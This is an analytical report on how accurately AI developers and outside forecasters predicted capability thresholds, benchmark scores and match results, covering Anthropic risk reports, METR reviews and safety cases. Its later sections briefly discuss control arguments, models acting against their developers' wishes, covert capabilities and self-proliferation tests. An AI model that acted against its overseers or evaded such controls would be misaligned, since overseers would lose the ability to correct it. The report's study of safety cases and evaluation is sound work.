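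The same thing happened in cybersecurity. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its models' score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex, released a week or so later, did not reach it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI was stating a planning assumption, so the result for GPT-5.2-Codex doesn't count against it, and the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex adds little support.

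| Warning | First model treated as over the threshold | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025, on weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, June 2025, on biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 1 month |
| OpenAI, December 2025, on cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 2 months |

Google DeepMind came closest to a false alarm. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert level for cyberattacks, which the company sets below the danger threshold, and that a revised model might cross the threshold within a few months. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also reached the alert level but not the threshold. Google DeepMind wasn't wrong, since it had said only that a crossing was possible, and an alert level is useful as a buffer only if models can reach it before the threshold.

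All these warnings were easier to make than the forecasts about AGI or Grok 5, because the developers had just tested a model and found it close to the threshold. They only had to assume that the next model would be somewhat better, which has usually been a safe assumption since 2024. Giving enough notice is harder. One month would not have been enough to build a safeguard that took as long as Anthropic's jailbreak project, although OpenAI had given a vaguer warning about biology almost five months ahead.

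### The forecasts Google DeepMind commissioned

Google DeepMind also sought forecasts from outside the company. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested the first Gemini models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and setting up copies without human help) and reasoning about themselves. The researchers found early signs of some dangerous abilities but no strong ones. They then commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would do well on the tests, and the median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029 depending on the ability.

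A developer paid outsiders to make these forecasts, and they had more information than most outsiders get, because the tests and the first results already existed. But a median date is a poor thing to score, because it gives the event a 50% chance of happening by that date, so the Brier penalty at that date is 0.25 whether or not the event has happened. The forecasts with medians in 2025 or 2026 therefore get 0.25 each, and those with later medians are still open.

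A better test would use other points in each forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance of success by the end of 2024 and an 80% chance by the end of 2026, and a model succeeded in mid-2025. Both forecasts would get a penalty of 0.04, the square of the 0.2 error. Before scoring the real forecasts, someone would have to run the 2024 tests on newer models under the original rules, since a good score on a different hacking test doesn't show that a model would pass these. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cybersecurity alert in 2025 suggests that the early end of the range was reasonable for hacking, but the alert had its own rules, so it can't replace the test result.

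### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for automated research is the hardest to define, and it has produced the most important forecasts. If AI makes AI research much faster, models could reach every other threshold sooner than anyone has planned for. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost no more than five times as high. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

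- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate.
- The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
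- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so ninefold annual growth becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic expected its models to approach this threshold, which it later changed. In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a trial risk report on Claude Opus 4 to show the kind of argument it expected to need for later models that crossed the threshold then in force. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic said the following February that when it released Claude Opus 4.5 it "knew future models would be close" to that threshold, and had therefore promised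 to write such reports for them. Anthropic's later account of what it knew is weak evidence, but the promise is good evidence that it expected something.

At that time, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy later in February 2026, and the current version concerns replacing the entire research staff. The forecast that models would be close to the old threshold may well have been right, but the company no longer reports whether its models have reached it.

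Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied heavily on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Much of the other evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also objected that the argument left out a danger short of full automation, in which AI greatly speeds up research that people still direct. Anthropic's November announcement was about this kind of acceleration.

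### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July. It concluded that progress had not yet doubled, but the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Progress was hard to assess partly because the models had reached the top of the clearest tests, which could no longer measure improvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software.

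The remaining measures gave conflicting results for an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on an overall index of ability, a lead he puts at about a month of ordinary progress. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave less attention to its general skills. If so, an overall index can miss improvements that speed up research.

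METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing employees. This gave it much more information than it had for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it based only on the company's internal report. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

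In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report had said that the signs pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

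The public statement was true, but it hid how close the result was to the threshold. With the policy's example of ninefold growth, a factor of 1.97 gives 76-fold growth in a year and a factor of 2 gives 81-fold, a difference too small for such rough measurements to detect. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.5, or 27-fold growth. METR did not say that Anthropic had certainly crossed the threshold, and most of the researchers who worked on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't by July.

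One reason for doubt is that the baseline depends on what caused an earlier speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Suppose an index rose by 10 points in 2024, by 15 in 2025 and at a rate of 25 a year in 2026. If AI caused the 2025 speed-up, the baseline is 10 and progress in 2026 is 2.5 times as fast, which meets the threshold. If something else caused it, the baseline is 15 and progress is 1.67 times as fast, which does not.

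### METR's estimate of the speed-up

In the second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

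The range is wider than it looks because the factor is an exponent. If the old rate was ninefold growth a year, 1.3 times that rate is 17-fold growth and 3 times is 729-fold. The central estimate equals Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends about as far below it as above. Based on this estimate alone, the rate of progress is about as likely as not to have doubled, though the policy also has other conditions.

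METR's question also differs slightly from Anthropic's. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the answer, but Anthropic's policy refers to overall ability. If models are improving faster at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones, METR's factor will be too high for the policy's purposes.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared the public findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

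Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say it had relied on unpublished evidence. It added that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

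The estimate still surprised many people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz also argues that the acceleration is hard to see from public models alone and becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are added. Developers have an advantage here because they can measure models that outsiders don't know exist.

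### Crossing a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared three versions of its filings for investors. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold.

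Anthropic has admitted that it sped up without realising it at the time, which is the clearest case on record of a developer failing to foresee this kind of change. No one has shown that Anthropic crossed a threshold without warning, but the threshold is meant to catch a speed-up early.

Anthropic based its announcement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

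The company relied on expectations because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". For example, an index might normally rise by one point a month, with individual models typically scoring within two points of the trend. If progress doubled, the new trend would pull away from the old one by only one point a month, so the gap would take four months to reach twice the usual scatter. The research behind those models would be older still, so a company that waited for proof would be making safety decisions about work it had already finished.

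Expecting a doubling is therefore a sensible trigger, but an odd thing to forecast. On 2 November Anthropic predicted that it might soon meet the threshold, which it could do simply by coming to expect a doubling, and eight days later it did. This is evidence that Anthropic was close to forming that expectation, but not that it can predict acceleration. The important forecast is that progress will accelerate, but Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to be, or by when. If the acceleration never comes, outsiders will have no date on which they can say the forecast failed.

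The practical consequences are also unclear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, to pursue unusually ambitious security research, and to test its models systematically for bad behaviour. It had finished another planned measure, the jailbreak project, 35 days before the announcement. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also requires an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic tied its decision to future models, it could argue that no current model triggers this rule.

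### Who decides whether the forecast came true

The developer usually defines a danger threshold, runs the tests and announces the result, whereas the final position settles a forecast about a game of chess or Go. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), make the final decision. A trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review, but had not done so for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the new risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

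Redefining a threshold can change whether a forecast is correct. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report says that the company's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. If someone had predicted in April that a model would reach the threshold by August, the prediction might be right under the old wording but wrong under the new wording.

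Anthropic said the new wording matched the danger more closely, which may be true. Mowshowitz thinks the scenario is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. If he is right, forecasting whether a model will reach a threshold mainly means predicting how dangerous the company's leaders will think it is at the time.

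The successful warnings of 2025 and early 2026 came true only in the sense that the company applied the safeguards. Each time, the company said only that it could not rule the ability out, or that it lacked definitive evidence, which is a much weaker finding than that the model had the ability. Suppose a developer applies safeguards to any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that ten models in a row each have a 20% chance. All ten get the safeguards, and on average two are dangerous. If the developer had given a 90% probability each time that the model would cross the threshold, its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.01 if the forecasts were scored on whether safeguards were applied, but 0.65 if they were scored on whether the model had the ability and exactly two did.

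Preparing for a threshold also makes a warning more likely to come true. Once a company has built the safeguards, applying them to a borderline model takes less work, and the company has already told the public to expect them. This is good for safety, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. But the cases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are better evidence that the developers prepared in time than that the developers knew what the models could do.

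## Developers' forecasts compared with outsiders'

Matches in games such as Go give the cleanest comparison between developers and outsiders, because a company can't redefine a win the way it can redefine a danger threshold. Percentages in the table are the program's forecast chance of winning the match unless marked otherwise, and each penalty is the squared error used in a Brier score. A dash means the forecaster gave no probability in advance.

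| Event | Developers' forecast | Penalty | Outsiders' forecast | Penalty | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1996 | None found | – | Anything from a Kasparov sweep to an easy win for Deep Blue | – | Lost |
| Deep Blue's rematch, 1997 | "very high confidence that we will do very well" | – | Most experts: at least four of the six points for Kasparov | – | Won |
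| Claudico, 2015 | 50% | 0.25 | Polk: an edge for the humans | – | Lost |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 50% | 0.25 | Go professionals: 5–10% per game, or 0.1–0.9% for the match | 0.98–1.00 | Won |
| | | | Good Judgment Open: 65% | 0.12 | |
| | | | Metaculus: 64% | 0.13 | |
| Libratus, 2017 | 50%, recalled afterwards | – | Betting odds: 17–20% | 0.64–0.69 | Won |
| OpenAI Five in San Francisco, August 2018 | "it could go either way" | – | An opponent, half joking: 80% | 0.04 | Won |
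| OpenAI Five at The International, August 2018 | Staff poll: below 50% | Below 0.25 | The same opponent: "The bots will win" | – | Lost |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | "we don't know what's going to happen" | – | None found | – | Won |
| AlphaStar on the public ladder, 2019 | None found | – | Irpan: would beat everyone in anonymous games | – | Beat some professionals, lost to others |

Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) helps narrow down the OpenAI staff poll. In it, research scientist Jonathan Raiman said that most of the team had expected "only a 30 percent to 40 percent chance to win", which gives a penalty of 0.09 to 0.16. Raiman spoke after the first defeat, but his figures agree with what Brockman had announced before it.

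AlphaGo's match against Lee is the only one for which both the developers and outsiders gave a number in advance. DeepMind's forecast of 50% scored far better than the professionals' estimates and somewhat worse than the forecasts from the two forecasting sites. For a fair comparison, the sites' forecasts have to come from before the first game. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, which would give a penalty of only 0.0004, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won two games.

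In a pre-match poll reported by Newsweek, 56.3% of 1,038 people expected Lee to win. That figure is the share who favored Lee, and it doesn't measure how likely they thought a win was. Each of them might have put his chance at 51% or 99%.

These cases are far too few for a calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the probability that forecasters gave them. Developers twice gave their programs exactly a 50% chance before a match, and the programs won one of the two. That result fits the forecasts but is weak evidence of good calibration, because programs with a 90% chance in each match would still win exactly one of two 18% of the time. The developers' penalties are low partly because none of their forecasts was far from 50%.

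### Contests on benchmark scores

Developers have published few probabilities about language models, whereas outsiders have made thousands of forecasts in organised contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, the set of school competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary-school to postgraduate level. The forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

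Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for 2023. He gave a probability for every possible score, so each result can be placed at a percentile of his distribution. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's results spread evenly across the percentiles. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Forecasters on Hypermind, the site Steinhardt had originally used, gave almost no chance to an MMLU score as high as the actual one. They had made the same mistake on both benchmarks the year before.

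Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records on other subjects, also underestimated AI progress. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%. A model beat it by June 2023. They had not foreseen Google's Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50% at about the time they answered. The AI experts gave higher forecasts, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva sooner.

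Despite the experts' advantage on AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found both groups about equally accurate on 38 questions of all kinds that had answers by mid-2025.

By 2025 forecasters were doing better on benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the values of several measures at the end of that year. The last column of the table shows the change in the median forecast as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast.

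| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Change anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
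| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The starting values include scores from OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. Some respondents answered before AI Digest had updated its reference figures, so they may have started from lower scores. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

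AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical members of the public. 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those respondents were about as accurate as the ones who expected such machines later.

### Where outsiders did worse

Respondents to the same survey were less accurate about OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium in 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The squared errors of these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average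 is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

OpenAI seems to have known more about the weapons risk than these outsiders, since it first warned about biology in February 2025, soon after the survey. But OpenAI also had the power to decide the answer to the survey question. Epoch AI suggests that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts and overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report the danger.

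Forecasters on Metaculus also did better on some kinds of question than others. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. An analysis of those 69 found no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers.

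The analysis used a log score, which rewards a forecaster for giving a high probability to what happens. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all its numerical questions, even though the AI contest offered prize money. The AI questions may have been harder. About 70% of the forecasts still scored better than one that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

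Surveys of AI researchers have varied in accuracy. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked two surveys in which Katja Grace asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The 352 respondents in 2016 did well, and were too early about as often as too late. In 2022 a mostly new group answered the same questions. When Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the group's median dates and some before the survey began. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey, but the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

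Alexander suspects that the 2016 survey was accurate partly by luck. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast moved back by three years. If researchers always call anything moderately difficult "about six years away", they will be right when asked six years before it happens, but wrong when asked again in the year it happens.

### Employees of AI companies

Most of these contests include both people who build AI and people who don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the panel's experts aren't all outsiders. They include industry leaders as well as scientists and policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of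 AI Research*. A contest that included many employees of OpenAI or Google would be weak evidence of what outsiders could predict without their help.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked AI company employees, academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the general public about AI progress and the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

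The survey is some evidence that executives' public forecasts do not represent what their employees expect. Karger and colleagues contrast it with public warnings such as Amodei's statement that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. But employees who build models have no special knowledge of how quickly other businesses will adopt them, so their main advantage would not help them much with economic forecasts. The first forecasts in the survey cannot be checked until 2030.

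Anthropic found a much larger gap when it asked about ability. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they seem to disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

Staff may expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased models. They may also have joined Anthropic because they already expected fast progress, in which case their optimism isn't evidence of inside knowledge. Anthropic could test this by asking new employees before they see internal results and again a year later. The 91% and 39% figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for either group in 2030.

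Professional forecasters and experts outside the companies remain more cautious than developers about broader milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. Some of this gap comes from differing definitions, because developers who expect artificial general intelligence by 2028 or 2029 often mean something less demanding.

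### Private results

The most obvious reason for developers and outsiders to disagree is that developers have seen results that others haven't. One entrant in Steinhardt's Hypermind contest later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Confidentiality rules kept him from correcting the forecast. The other entrants' median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 then set the record of 86.4%.

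Knowing a measure's current value can help developers forecast it. AI Digest told its respondents that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $4.7 billion, but that figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion, as their managers would have known. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the respondents' error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

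In games, outsiders often judged an older version of the program than the one that would play. The Go professionals estimated AlphaGo's October 2015 strength reasonably well, but didn't account for the five months of improvement that followed. Outsiders had even less information before the October match itself. Fan Hui and the referee, Toby Manning, both told Nature afterwards that they had expected Fan to win, in interviews that Scientific American reprinted.

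Private results help only if developers can work out what they imply. AlphaGo's team had many test games against programs but none against a player of Lee's strength. A developer can therefore know far more than outsiders and still forecast less accurately, as DeepMind did compared with users of Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Results from the same kind of test are more useful. For example, OpenAI's staff knew before The International that their system had lost to human teams in private.

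### Control over the date

Developers usually choose when to hold a match or publish a score, so the announcement itself is evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a program is strong enough to beat the champion. The developers would schedule a match 80% of the time if the program was strong enough, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Once they announce one, the outsider should raise the chance to

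(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

The announcement is weaker evidence of a strong program when losing would do the developers little harm. If they would schedule the match 60% of the time even with a program that was too weak, the same calculation gives only 25%. AlphaGo's televised match and AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games differed in roughly this way. It made sense to take the scheduling of AlphaGo's match as a sign of strength, but Irpan read too much into the AlphaStar announcement.

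Developers' records are also hard to compare with outsiders' because developers decide when to test their systems and when to announce the results. According to Korzekwa's timeline, DeepMind already knew in early January 2019 whether AlphaStar could beat MaNa, while outsiders would still have had to forecast it.

### Publicity and low expectations

Developers also have reasons to misstate what they expect. A company seeking customers or investors may want to sound confident about its next model. Before a match, it may prefer to call the result uncertain, because more people will watch if the outcome is in doubt and an unexpected win is more impressive.

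Before the Lee match, DeepMind gave itself an even chance in its press material, while Newsweek reported Hassabis saying he was "confident" of winning. Both statements can be honest, because a person with a 60% chance of winning might call himself confident and also call the match roughly even. But a scorer who used only one statement could make DeepMind look cautious or bold, depending on which one they chose.

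Developers may also say 50% so often because they have an incentive to sound modest. A team that says 50% avoids the embarrassment of saying 80% and losing, and still gets credit if it wins. But a team that picks opponents of about its own strength would honestly forecast 50% too. Public statements alone can't show which explanation is right. Private forecasts recorded before the match could, because only a team that was playing down its chances would have a higher private figure.

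Outsiders also have motives that can bias their forecasts. Lee Sedol was promoting a match he was competing in, and a professional who doubts a program may be defending the standing of the game. Forecasting sites reward accuracy, but that incentive doesn't make up for missing information. People who bet on the Libratus match had money at stake and still badly underrated the program.

Outsiders can also misjudge developers' motives. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one reason the respondents' forecast was 20 points too low.

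### The planning fallacy

Developers may be too optimistic even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 university students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as it possibly could, their average estimate was 48.6 days.

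Buehler and colleagues also asked people to think aloud while predicting. Most described how they planned to do the work and paid little attention to how long similar tasks had taken before. When they remembered being late, they tended to blame unusual causes outside their control. The bias disappeared in an experiment that had people connect their past experience to the current task. Observers made more use of that experience and instead overestimated how long other people would take.

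Some AI projects fit this pattern. In October 1990 the Deep Blue team predicted that its machine would play its first game in 1992, 15 to 26 months later. The full machine first played under tournament conditions in February 1996, after 64 months. That was 2.5 to 4.3 times the forecast, while the students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. Musk also repeatedly pushed back his dates for Grok 5. He explained that xAI had to rewrite its training software, which is the kind of specific cause that people discount when they make their next forecast.

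Altman's dates for GPT-5 were fairly accurate once the release was a few months away, and Anthropic finished its jailbreak project almost three months early. The planning fallacy is only a tendency, so these cases don't refute it, but they are a reason not to multiply every developer's date by a fixed correction factor.

The comparison with students doesn't apply when developers predict what a system will be able to do rather than when they will finish it. A laboratory that trains a model for longer than expected may release it late, just as a student who works for longer than expected finishes a thesis late, but the model may also be much more capable than the laboratory predicted. The planning fallacy therefore can't explain why the gold-medal score of OpenAI's model at the Mathematical Olympiad surprised the company's researchers.

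The students were also forecasting their own work, whereas a chief executive forecasts the work of hundreds of people and depends on what they report. A company can change what it releases more easily than a student can change what counts as a finished thesis. And if AI tools are speeding up the work, the next project may go faster than past ones did. Basing forecasts on past projects, which helped Buehler's participants, could then make developers too cautious.

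### Company managers and stock analysts

Financial forecasts offer a closer comparison because insiders and outsiders predict the same number. In *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012), Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared companies' forecasts of their own annual earnings per share with stock analysts' forecasts. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, for example when a company had unusually large inventories or spare capacity, or was losing money. Analysts were more accurate when earnings moved closely with economy-wide factors such as national output or energy costs.

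If AI developers resemble managers, they should be best at predicting what they largely control, such as a model's release date or how much computing power it will use. There is reasonable evidence for this. Altman was accurate about release dates a few months ahead, and Marin forecast its largest Delphi run's loss to within 0.2%. Developers should be worse at predicting outcomes that depend on the rest of the economy. Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code fits this pattern, because it was much closer to being right for his own company than for businesses in general.

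There is less evidence that outsiders are better at forecasting those wider effects. AI Digest's respondents predicted about half the revenue that the three companies earned. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Analysts have decades of data on how companies respond to energy prices and economic growth, but nobody has comparable data on how businesses and voters respond to AI models that improve within months.

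Managers also forecast under stricter conditions than AI developers do. Accounting rules define earnings per share, auditors check the accounts, and companies report the result on a regular schedule. Hutton and colleagues could therefore compare many forecasts of the same kind from many companies. An AI developer may predict a benchmark score and then never mention the benchmark again. When it does report the score, it usually sets the test conditions itself.

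## What the record means for safety cases

A developer's control over its own test conditions matters most when the developer uses forecasts to argue that a system is safe enough to release. It can make this argument in a safety case, a method that *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) traces to nuclear energy, aviation, railways and other industries.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The table applies them to an invented example about hacking.

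| Part | What the developer has to provide | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An outcome: the system is safe enough | Releasing the model will not noticeably raise the risk of a serious cyberattack |
| Evidence | Test results and the assumptions behind them | The model failed all 100 attempts to break into a copy of a company's network |
| Argument | Why the evidence is relevant and sufficient | A model that can't break into the copy can't help anyone break into a real network |
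| Setting | The conditions under which the argument holds | Customers use the model through the company's website until its successor replaces it |

A safety case has to make a claim about the outcome. Showing that staff followed a standard or ran the best available tests isn't enough, because the system could still be dangerous. The evidence also covers only a particular setting, so the developer in the example would need new evidence before letting customers download the model and train it further. Safety engineers also update a safety case throughout a system's life, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

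*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system isn't capable of causing one (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent it (a control argument), or that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. For much more powerful systems, people might have to use the fourth kind, deferring to AI advisers that have earned their trust.

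While models are weak, the easiest safety argument to make is that they lack the ability to cause severe harm. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the British government's AI Security Institute reasoned that ability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time couldn't pose them. The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI later published a template for arguing that a system can't carry out cyberattacks. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that developers use safety cases to carry out the plans in their safety policies.

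In practice, developers combine several kinds of argument. Anthropic makes eight claims in the part of its August 2026 risk report on models acting against their developers' wishes. The first is an inability claim, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Most of the others concern how likely the models are to misbehave and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Another is that Anthropic has analysed the possible routes to harm well enough.

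### Where an inability argument depends on judgement

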